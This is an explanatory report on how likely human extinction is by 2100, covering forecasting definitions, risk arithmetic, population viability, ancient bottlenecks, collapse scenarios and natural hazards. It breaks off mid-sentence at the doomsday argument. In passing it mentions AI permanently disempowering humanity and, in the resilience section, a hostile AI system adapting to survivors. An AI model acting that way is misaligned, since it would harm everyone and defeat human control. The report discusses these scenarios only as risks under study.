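# How Likely Is Human Extinction This Century? Catastrophe Scenarios, Expert Surveys and Their Limits

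## What counts as extinction, and how its probability is stated

Human extinction is the end of the human species. Naturalists did not accept that species die out until around 1800, when the French anatomist Georges Cuvier showed that many fossil animals had no living counterparts. Writers soon considered that humans could die out too. Lord Byron imagined a comet striking the Earth, and Mary Shelley imagined a plague. Nuclear weapons made human extinction a practical question after 1945. In the early 1980s, atmospheric scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the whole planet. Researchers have since added engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI) to the hazards they study, which also include asteroids, very large volcanic eruptions, climate change and natural pandemics.

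Published estimates of the chance that humans go extinct by 2100 range from zero to well over one in ten. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the hazards, and some comes from people answering different questions about different periods. The second source is fairly easy to clear up.

### The outcomes

Strictly, human extinction means that every human has died, or that no group able to reproduce remains. Forecasters need a threshold that someone could check, so the organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 set it at a world population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. A user named lbiii (2024) set the same threshold for a question about AI and extinction before 2100 on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. A few thousand survivors might conceivably rebuild the species, so a forecast on this definition should be, if anything,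 slightly higher than a forecast of literal extinction.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. The tournament's organisers defined it as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over several decades, so it is unclear whether any event in recorded history meets this definition. Collapse is the breakdown of states, trade and industry. It could follow a global catastrophe or happen with far fewer deaths, and the survivors may or may not recover.

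An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished such outcomes from disasters he called endurable, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. These would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them. Because the distinction depends on recovery, the death toll matters only indirectly. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several examples that need not involve extinction: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced technology never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world forever, and climate change so extreme that the Earth permanently supports far fewer people. Permanent disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe, in which humans survive but lose control of their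 future for good, in most versions to AI systems.

It is hard to establish that a catastrophe is permanent. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines a world dictatorship that its subjects have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. She argues that it should still count as an existential catastrophe, because the takeover has shifted nearly all the probability from much better futures to much worse ones. That seems right, but people living under such a regime could not confirm that an existential catastrophe had happened, whereas a population count would be enough to identify a global catastrophe.

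One person can therefore truthfully give a different probability for each outcome. The forecaster and figures in this table are invented, and all the figures cover the period up to 2100.

| Outcome | What qualifies | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% |
| Collapse | States, trade and industry break down, with or without later recovery | 6% |
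| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects | 5% |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans survive but lose control of their future for good | 3% |
| Human extinction | Nobody survives, or no group able to reproduce | 1% |

The 5% for existential catastrophe is the sum of 1% for extinction, 3% for disempowerment and 1% for other permanent losses, such as a collapse without recovery. The 12% for catastrophe does not include all of that 5%, since an AI system or a dictator might take permanent control without first killing a tenth of humanity. Extinction could also, in principle, occur without meeting the 10% threshold if births declined slowly enough. A journalist would report 12% after asking this forecaster about "catastrophe" but 1% after asking about extinction.

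Real figures differ for the same reason. In a 2003 book, the British astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation would collapse at 1 in 2. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord later put existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord points out that Rees meant collapse of any kind, while Ord's own figure covers only extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The two figures therefore don't show which of them thought extinction more likely.

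P(doom), slang for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, is more ambiguous than most such terms. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay replying to a book which argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, puts P(doom) at 2.6%. That figure covers misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) killing or disempowering everyone. The essay gives a separate figure, about 8%, for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. A reader could fairly quote 2.6%, 8% or their sum, over 10%, as the writer's estimate of the danger from AI, but could not work out the probability of extinction from any of them.

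In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says his team spent about six months on its definitions. He is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. His team had found that earlier writers used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

### The period, and annual against century risk

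Most forecasters who set a date choose 2100, and in this report "near to medium term" means the years up to about 2100. The time horizon can affect a forecast as much as the outcome being forecast. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI sceptics and people worried about AI differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, but gave 30% and 40% respectively for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

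Authors also switch between risk per year and risk per century. The conversion goes through the chance of survival. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of getting through one year is 0.9999, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.9999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 0.990. The risk over the century is what remains, just under 1%. In general, with an annual risk p and a period of n years,

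risk over the period = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and, going the other way,

annual risk = 1 − (1 − risk over the period)^(1/n).

Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024) uses this second form to convert the tournament's forecasts up to 2100 into annual ones. The same method converts Ord's 1 in 6 per century to about 0.18% a year.

| Annual risk, if constant | Risk over the 74 years to the end of 2100 | Risk over a century |
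|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.007% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.74% | 1.0% |
| 0.18% | 12.6% | 16.7% (1 in 6) |
| 1% | 52% | 63% |

Multiplying a small annual risk by the number of years gives roughly the total risk. This stops working as the risk grows, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier years. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, not 100%. The table also shows that the risk over the next century differs from the risk by 2100. At a constant rate, a risk of 1 in 6 per century is about 1 in 8 over the years remaining until 2100.

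The formula assumes that the risk is steady, which is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for a technology that might be dangerous mainly while it is new. If all of a 1 in 6 risk fell within a particular twenty years, the annual risk would be about 0.9% during those years and zero in the others, so the average of 0.18% would not match the risk in any year.

### The event, and extinction given the event

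Nearly every estimate for a single hazard combines two judgements, whether or not the author spells them out. One is the probability that the event happens at all. The other is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened; in this case, the chance that nobody survives given that the event has happened. Their product is the chance of extinction from that hazard:

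P(extinction from the hazard) = P(event) × P(extinction given the event)

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening by 2100 and, if it happens, a 1% chance of leaving no survivors able to carry on the species. The chance that it causes extinction is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The disaster would still deserve a great deal of attention because a 10% chance is very high, but the extinction figure alone would make it look remote.

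Splitting the estimate is useful mostly because it shows where forecasters disagree. A second invented forecaster might give the event only a 0.5% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if it happens. This forecaster also arrives at 1 in 1,000 but disagrees with the first about both parts of the estimate. Evidence that the event had become more likely would raise both forecasters' totals, while evidence about the survivors' prospects would bear directly on their 1% and 20% estimates of extinction after the event.

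Forecasting sites use the split in their questions. A series of Metaculus questions called Ragnarök, to which a user named Tamay (2018) contributed, treats a fall of 10% in the world's population within five years as a global catastrophe. One follow-up concerns whether a global climate disaster, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. Metaculus users can also forecast whether extinction would follow within twenty years if the population fell below 400 million. A 95% fall from today's population of about eight billion would leave about 400 million people, so even the threshold in the climate question is far short of extinction.

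Both factors have to refer to the same event. Multiplying the probability of any nuclear war, including one with a single detonation, by the chance of extinction after an all-out exchange gives a figure that is too high. Adding the probabilities of extinction from different hazards gives a good enough estimate of the total if the risks are small and each extinction scenario is counted only once. Extinction by a pandemic after a war had weakened the world's defences against it could easily be counted under both war and pandemics.

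### Where the numbers come from, and whose they are

Estimates of either factor come from four kinds of source. Past frequencies, such as how often large asteroids have hit Earth, are little help in assessing a technology with no history. Models calculate physical, biological or social consequences, such as the cooling after a nuclear war, but their results depend on uncertain inputs. Scenario analysis means spelling out the steps by which a hazard could lead to extinction and judging whether each is plausible, which does not always yield a number. Expert judgement means asking informed people for a probability. It is available for every hazard, but for the newest ones there is little to check it against.

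Most of the headline figures come from expert judgement, and the surveys distinguish two kinds of respondent. A domain expert specialises in the hazard under discussion, so a scholar of nuclear strategy is a domain expert on nuclear war but a layperson on pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the 2022 tournament, contrasts domain experts with generalists, meaning superforecasters.

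A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The label comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored to find out who could predict geopolitical events, and how. The organisers put the best performers of the first year, the top 2% according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, two years in a row, and did not slip back towards the average as would be expected if their scores had been mostly luck.

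That is good evidence of a real skill. The evidence comes from questions about things like foreign elections, protests and the price of gold, which resolve soon enough for forecasts to be scored. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most research on how to elicit forecasts concerns events whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Nearly everyone puts the probability of extinction by 2100 well outside that range, so the forecasting record applies to it only in part.

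A group's estimates can be summarized in one figure by the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked by size, or the mean, which is their sum divided by the number of people. Suppose five forecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 40%. The median is 1% and the mean is 8.7%. If the highest estimate rose from 40% to 90%, the mean would more than double, to 18.7%, and the median would stay at 1%. Extinction surveys tend to produce many tiny estimates and a few very large ones, so a mean reported alone may not match anyone's opinion. The median, however, would hardly reflect the views of a well-informed minority that had good reason for alarm.

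The median risks for separate hazards also may not add up to the median total risk. If three forecasters each give a 3% risk to a different one of three hazards and zero to the other two, they all put the total risk at 3%, so the median total is 3%. But the median for each hazard is zero, because two of the three forecasts are zero. A reader who added a group's medians for AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other hazards could therefore get a figure well below the group's median for extinction from all causes.

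## Why mass death is not the same as extinction: survivors and small populations

Most analysts think a catastrophe could kill billions of people and still leave enough survivors for the species to continue. The simplest reason is the size of the population, about 8.2 billion today. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave 82 million, about the population of Germany, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000. To bring the population below 5,000, the 2022 tournament's threshold for extinction, a disaster would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive.

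Humans also live in almost every climate on land and get their food in very different ways. Some communities farm mainly for themselves, and a few have hardly any contact with outsiders. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these environments, and the few survivors would have to be unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the danger or fail to respond to it.

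### How many people are enough

A disaster could leave too few survivors for humanity to last. For other species, conservation biologists estimate the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to persist over a stated period. A small group can die out through bad luck, such as a hard winter or a run of male births. Its members also end up breeding with relatives, which makes harmful inherited traits appear more often.

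Published estimates of minimum viable population size are mostly in the thousands. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook, Traill and Bradshaw, 2006) gives a median of 1,377 individuals, based on long-term population records for 1,198 species. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) pools published estimates for 212 species and gives a median of 4,169. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* gives a median of 5,816 adults for 102 vertebrate species.

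The 1,377 is for a 90% chance of lasting 100 years, while the two higher figures are for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans would be about a thousand years. To make their estimates comparable, Traill and colleagues worked out how much each choice matters. By their coefficients, raising the required chance of survival from 90% to 99% multiplies the population needed by about 8.6. Going from 4 generations to 40 multiplies it by about 2.7, and allowing for inbreeding, where the original modeller had ignored it, by about 3.4. Even so, choices like these explained only about 6% of the variation between estimates. Body size and generation length were poor guides too, and the three biologists concluded that there is no short cut to a species' figure, so we can't simply read off a number for humans.

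In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez published one of the few detailed analyses of whether a collapse would lead to extinction. She took the smallest viable human population to be between 100 and 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, put it at one group of around 300.

Rodriguez's figure differs from the biologists' partly because they measure different things. Hers is the number of people needed to carry enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, while theirs is the number needed to make a population nearly certain to survive centuries of chance misfortunes. A group of 1,000 people could fall well short of the biologists' standard and still have a fair chance. Rodriguez also points out that a population below the minimum is not doomed. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, she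 writes, descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population has high rates of several inherited diseases, but it grew quickly. Those 350 lived among other people in a working economy, though, so the example is relevant to inbreeding but not to hunger or weather.

Growth would help human survivors more than it helps most endangered animals, which often stay rare because their habitat has gone. Survivors of a global catastrophe would have plenty of land, unless the catastrophe had ruined it. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that a population growing at the 1960s rate of 2.2% a year increases about tenfold in a century, and that a farming population growing at a pre-industrial pace would take about 240 years to do the same. At the slower pace, 300 people would become 5,000 in roughly three centuries, but they would be vulnerable for much of that time. Traill, Brook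 and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (2010) and concluded that a population needs thousands of individuals, not hundreds, for an acceptable chance of surviving shocks, so 300 looks optimistic for a single isolated group.

### Small populations in the past

Genetic evidence might show whether human ancestors ever survived a collapse to a very small population. Hu, Hao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. Past changes in population size alter the balance between rare and common genetic variants, so they counted how many people in the sample carried each variant and used their program, FitCoal, to find the population history that best reproduced those counts. They concluded that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals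 around 930,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*, and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. The total population would have been larger, since the figure leaves out children and others who did not breed.

If Hu and colleagues are right, a population of that size lasted for nearly 5,000 generations, far longer than the 40 that conservation biologists usually consider. Other geneticists doubt that the crash happened. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) noticed in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* that it shows up in the genomes of African populations but not in those of non-Africans. That is odd because the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago and so had the same ancestors at the time of the supposed crash.

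Deng and colleagues then tested FitCoal on a population history they had constructed, with only a mild decline that would leave almost the same tally of variants as the crash. From that tally, FitCoal wrongly inferred a severe crash. Two other programs, working from simulated genomes, recovered the mild decline roughly correctly. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, also found that a history without the bottleneck fits the real data better.

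Several of the original researchers replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested FitCoal against ten billion simulations alongside mushi, the program Deng and colleagues used to build their milder history. It reports that FitCoal was more accurate and recovered a simulated bottleneck that mushi missed. That is good evidence that FitCoal can find a real crash, but the critics had complained that it also finds false ones. *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins* (Gutenkunst, 2026) reports that the FitCoal researchers attribute Deng's result to details of the testing.

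Gutenkunst, a biologist at the University of Arizona, raises the more basic problem that the method assumes human ancestors formed one freely mixing population, when the evidence increasingly suggests many groups that separated and interbred. He also cites an analysis combining three kinds of genetic evidence that gave little support to a dramatic crash. Zhou and colleagues think the fossil record fits the bottleneck, but Chris Stringer, quoted in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, would expect a wider gap in the record if the climate had hit populations everywhere.

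On present evidence, the bottleneck is more likely to be an artefact than a real event. Even if it did happen, it offers limited reassurance about the future, because it is only one case of a small population lasting a very long time, and a line that died out would have left no descendants to study.

Later evidence also makes a better-known near-extinction story unlikely. About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano in Sumatra produced one of the largest eruptions of the past few million years, and some researchers thought the cold that followed had cut humanity to a few thousand people. But plant remains and charcoal in the bed of Lake Malawi in East Africa, for example, show little disturbance from the time when the ash fell. People with stone tools lived through the eruption, so it is now modest evidence of human resilience.

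### Would collapse finish off the survivors?

Unlike these ancestors, most survivors of a modern catastrophe would never have had to find their own food. Rodriguez examined this worry. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, for more than six months. She then judged whether each of three hypothetical catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation.

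If half of humanity died and nothing else was damaged, as in a pandemic, she thought extinction exceedingly unlikely. If 90% died in a disaster that also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate, she thought it very unlikely. If 99.99% died with similar damage, leaving 800,000 people, she thought it fairly unlikely. (She once wrote "fairly likely" about this last case, evidently by mistake, since her summary and closing judgement both contradict that.) Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or climate.

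Much of her argument rests on what she calls the grace period, the time survivors could live on leftover food, fuel, tools and medicine while learning to produce their own. Its length depends on how many people survive. By her 2020 estimate, four billion survivors would use up the supplies in several months to a year, and in the 2021 interview she said the grain would last only a week or two. She expects violent competition and mass starvation in that case. With 800,000 survivors, food would spoil before they could eat it all, and she thinks supplies would last well over a decade.

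She also counts between one and two billion subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves. Even if only a tenth of them could keep farming, more than 50 million people would very likely survive.

The strongest evidence Rodriguez found against this optimism comes from explorers. More than a hundred men of the Franklin Expedition died slowly in the Arctic, though fit and well supplied, because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have knives, lighters, books and, in many places, neighbours with the right skills. She found that a popular survival handbook contained nearly all the facts that would have saved several lost expeditions. But knowing a fact does not guarantee being able to use it, and she names the difficulty of surviving on basic knowledge as her biggest uncertainty about the mildest case.

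It is similarly hard to predict from past disasters how survivors of a global collapse would treat each other. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after disasters. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that trains were running in Japan's bombed cities by about the second day. But those cities were in a country that still functioned, and survivors of a worldwide collapse could not expect outside help.

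Her other main argument is that many separate groups would all have to fail. If there are k groups, each with a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(all groups die out) = q^k

The table gives some of her results for 800,000 survivors.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 99% | Practically zero |
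| 800 | 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez's small totals depend on the assumption that groups of survivors die out independently of one another. She argues that a drought or an outbreak in one region would rarely affect distant groups, especially once long-distance travel had stopped. She acknowledges that a cold climate would affect everyone to some degree, and that any such link makes her figures too low.

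Suppose the formula also includes a 5% chance of a common cause that wipes out every group, and the groups' fates are otherwise independent. The chance of extinction is then at least 5%, whether there are 80 groups or 80,000. The result depends almost entirely on how likely a common cause is, which the table does not estimate.

Small groups would also have to meet. Rodriguez calculated that if the 800,000 survivors were spread evenly over the land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. That seems manageable in a generation, unless fear of disease or violence kept people apart for decades.

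She reports spending five to ten hours on whether people could survive without critical systems and about one hour on whether scattered groups would find each other, and she called her estimates of supplies very rough. In response, one commenter argued that losing half the population would not cause a collapse at all, since the need for food would halve while farmland and power stations remained intact. Another thought that workers would stay at home during such a pandemic, that industry would fail, and that desperate people might then hunt edible species to extinction. Her conclusions are best read as a careful first estimate, and her ranking of the three cases is more reliable than her estimate of the point at which extinction becomes likely.

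### Islands and uneven damage

Any disaster that leaves survivors will probably leave more in some places than in others, and islands are the clearest example. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, New Zealand, Tasmania and the Pacific islands come up as places that some catastrophes might barely touch. After a nuclear war, the Southern Hemisphere would probably cool less than the Northern, and fishing would help to feed coastal communities. New Zealand alone has about five million people, a thousand times the tournament's threshold for extinction. If one such country kept its farms and institutions going, human survival would not depend on whether scattered groups could find each other.

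Distance protects less against a hazard that acts everywhere, and an island state would still lose its imports of fuel, machine parts and medicine. One of Rodriguez's commenters pointed out that refugees might overwhelm places where farming was still possible. Isolated groups may also lose skills over time, because each generation may copy a skill less well when few people learn it. Rodriguez mentions Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats, and a group of Tasmanians who apparently lost the ability to make fire.

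### Where resilience could fail

Rodriguez set aside the possibility of a second catastrophe, which is probably the most important gap in her analysis. An unrelated disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has just under a 10% chance of striking within ten years of the first, and most such disasters would still leave survivors, so coincidence alone is not a large worry. But disasters are often linked. A war can destroy the hospitals and laboratories that would have contained an epidemic, and famine can start a war. A second disaster would also hit a smaller population with fewer stores, so it might do far more harm than the same event would today. Some links reduce the danger, since disease spreads slowly when few people travel. Nobody has good estimates of the net effect, and an analyst who assesses hazards one at a time will miss these links.

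A lasting hazard is also harder to survive than a brief one. Rodriguez's survivors live off their stores until conditions improve, and she expects the cooling after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact to last between one and ten years. If each of 800 groups instead faced a 1% chance of dying out every year, about 720 would remain after ten years. After a thousand years, there would be about a 97% chance that all of them had died out, assuming none ever grew, split or resettled empty land. Real groups would do all three in a recovering world, unless the hazard stopped them. Some writers on AI argue that a hostile AI system would be especially hard to outlast because, unlike a cold climate, it could respond to what survivors did.

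Survivors might also stabilise their numbers but never rebuild industry, until an asteroid or a very large eruption killed them centuries later. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most, since people would have written knowledge and old machines to copy, and that natural hazards would be unlikely to end the species in that time. Her estimate is a guess, but the exact figure matters little for forecasts up to 2100, because a slow failure to recover would cause almost no extinctions by then. Failure to recover could still be an existential catastrophe, and one of her commenters worried at least as much about survivors building a permanently worse society as about their dying out.

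## Natural hazards: what humanity's long survival implies

Rodriguez thought natural hazards were unlikely to wipe out a slowly recovering population within a couple of thousand years. The main evidence for that kind of judgement is that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years despite the risk from asteroids, volcanic eruptions and exploding stars. If such hazards often wiped out species like ours, we would probably not have lasted this long.

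In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. A long survival record covers all natural hazards, including those nobody has thought of, whereas adding up the risks from a list of known hazards could miss some.

### The survival record

If the yearly risk of extinction is m, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − m)^T. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance is about 10%. Humans could have been that lucky, so it is less certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 87,000.

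The result depends on when the record starts. The 200,000-year figure comes from fossils of modern humans in Ethiopia, and a skull from Morocco may extend the record to 315,000 years. The genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct relatives, goes back about two million years.

| Length of the record | Chance of surviving that long | Yearly risk that gives this chance | Same risk over a century |
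|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
| 2 million years | 1 in a million | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |
| 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% |

The risk up to 2100 is about three-quarters of the century figure.

These are upper limits, and a much smaller risk would fit the record even better. The 10% in the second row is the chance of lasting this long if the risk were exactly 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the true risk exceeds 1 in 87,000. To calculate that second probability, one would have to start from some prior opinion about the risk.

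The two-million-year figure is the most reassuring but also the least reliable, because the genus would have survived as long as any one of its species did, and several died out. A single species could therefore face a higher risk than the record of the whole genus suggests.

The method also works if the risk has varied, but the limit then applies to the average over the whole period. A hazard that became ten times worse a century ago would hardly change a 200,000-year average. For the same reason, the method is nearly useless for new technologies. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and even a 2.8% yearly risk of extinction would have left a 10% chance of surviving this long.

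Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They illustrate this with President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from natural hazards. The one in a thousand is an assumption, so the comparison shows only that even a small chance of a nuclear war causing extinction would be enough to put that year's risk above the natural limit.

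### Could we have seen any other record?

If early humans had died out, no one would be here to study their history. Any species that can study its own past will therefore find that it has survived, however dangerous that past was. Researchers call this an observer selection effect, and it could make a risky past look safe.

How much we can learn about extinction risk from humanity's long survival depends on how a species comes to develop science. Imagine a thousand planets, each with a species like ours that faces a high yearly risk of extinction and takes exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Nearly all the species die out first, and the few that remain all have a 200,000-year record of survival. They can learn nothing about the risk from that record, because they would have it whether the risk was high or low.

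Suppose that science can appear early or late, by chance. On the dangerous planets, most species that develop science do so early, because few last long enough to develop it late. Their scientists find short records of survival. A species that finds a long record is therefore more likely to live on a safe planet.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled both cases and some in between. When the ability to do science arrives by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if that rate is extremely low, the 1 in 87,000 limit loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000. The bias becomes severe only when early science is almost impossible, as in a version where science needs a long sequence of steps and the chance of completing them within 10,000 years of the first modern humans is less than one in a trillion.

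They find such confidence unrealistic. Their evidence is that some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. They argue that if the timing varied by more than 100,000 years, science could have developed much earlier.

That is suggestive, but making art is very different from dating fossils. Science may have needed farming, and farming may have needed the mild climate of the past 10,000 years or so. The only earlier warm period in the 200,000-year record began about 130,000 years ago, so even then humans might have had one chance to start sooner.

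The record of other species does not suggest that humans have been extraordinarily lucky. It is a better check because those species' survival had little to do with whether anyone would be here to study them. The highest estimate of the mammal extinction rate that the three researchers cite works out to a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions, in which many widespread groups of species disappear together, have happened about once every 30 million years on a generous count.

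### Asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars

The known hazards offer another check on the calculation. If one of them could kill everyone and happened more often than the survival record allows, the calculation would contain an error. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates of how often these hazards occur, which can be converted into chances per century.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
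|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 or 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 or 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

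Only the very large eruptions come near the limits. The two intervals between such eruptions come from different studies, and the more recent one is 17,000 years. At that rate, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen of them, including Toba, which did early humans little lasting harm, so eruptions of this size do not usually cause human extinction. Flood basalts are much larger, and geologists link them to several mass extinctions, but they are so rare that they add almost nothing to the risk by 2100.

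Stellar explosions are the only natural hazard in the table that people could do nothing about. A supernova or a gamma-ray burst (a brief, intense beam of radiation from a distant star) could destroy much of the ozone layer. Estimates of the chance of a dangerous explosion vary by a factor of two or more, but the difference has no practical importance when the chance is around one in a million per century.

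The asteroid that probably ended the age of the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, was about ten kilometres across. Ord thinks a similar impact would threaten human extinction, while Salotti argued in a 2022 analysis that some human populations would survive. Such an impact could start fires around the world, damage the ozone layer and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, so survival would depend largely on stored food and on how quickly the sky cleared. Researchers have not studied the human consequences closely, and the dispute is unresolved.

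Asteroid impacts add very little to the risk of human extinction this century. Impacts severe enough to disrupt plant growth worldwide happen about once every 15 million years. Even if every one of them killed everybody, the risk would be 1 in 150,000 per century. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the large objects that pass near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it. Mainly because of those searches, Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid over one kilometre at about 1 in 120,000 for the next hundred years, far below the 1 in 5,000 that the long-run average implies.

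### Weaknesses that early humans lacked

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that deep history provides little insight into natural risk today, because the people exposed to a hazard can change even when the hazard does not. A standard formula for things that have never yet failed, one divided by three times the number of years survived, gives him a yearly extinction risk of about 2 in a million. He accepts the arithmetic but doubts whether a figure derived from scattered bands of foragers applies to billions of people who depend on global trade and electricity.

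Solar storms are his clearest example. In 1859 a burst of material from the Sun disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often such a storm occurs range from once a century to once in 500 years, so humans have lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them. Nearly all did no harm because there was nothing for them to damage. A storm of that size today could disable power networks and satellites, and surviving the earlier ones is no evidence of how well people would cope.

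Baum sees similar weaknesses elsewhere. A moderate eruption could do outsized damage near Taiwan, which makes much of the world's semiconductor supply, or near the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route. Modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out with a single isolated group. A natural event could even help to start a war. He counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the atmosphere and prompted some kind of military reaction. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American early-warning radar, and US forces suspected the Soviet Union of jamming it. Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, also think people often underestimate what natural hazards could do to complex societies.

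The objection is strong against using the survival record to dismiss the risk of collapse. Civilisation did not exist for most of the 200,000 years, so the record doesn't show how easily a civilisation collapses. The objection is weaker on extinction, because a blackout or a broken supply chain would do least harm to the subsistence farmers whom Rodriguez expects to survive. Baum has to imagine a future without such farmers to show how extinction could become more likely. He also accepts that any unknown natural hazard that nobody could survive must be very rare, and that population growth and wider settlement have probably reduced some risks.

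Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had partly anticipated his argument. They note that for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction, modern conditions would have to have made it 14 to 870 times more dangerous than their limits allow. Humans would then have created most of that risk, and whether to call it natural would be a question of classification.

### The doomsday argument

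A different way of reasoning from humanity's past can give a much higher estimate of extinction risk. It dates back to 1983 work by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and relies on the Copernican principle, the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special position. PhilPapers' *Doomsday argument*, a scholarly overview, separates two main versions. One, which the philosopher John Leslie defends, shifts probability towards theories on which humanity ends early. The other uses only something's age to predict how long it will last.

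The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied the age version to humans. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumed only that he was a random intelligent observer. Let P be the species' past duration, F its future duration, and r the fraction of its total lifetime that has already gone by, so that

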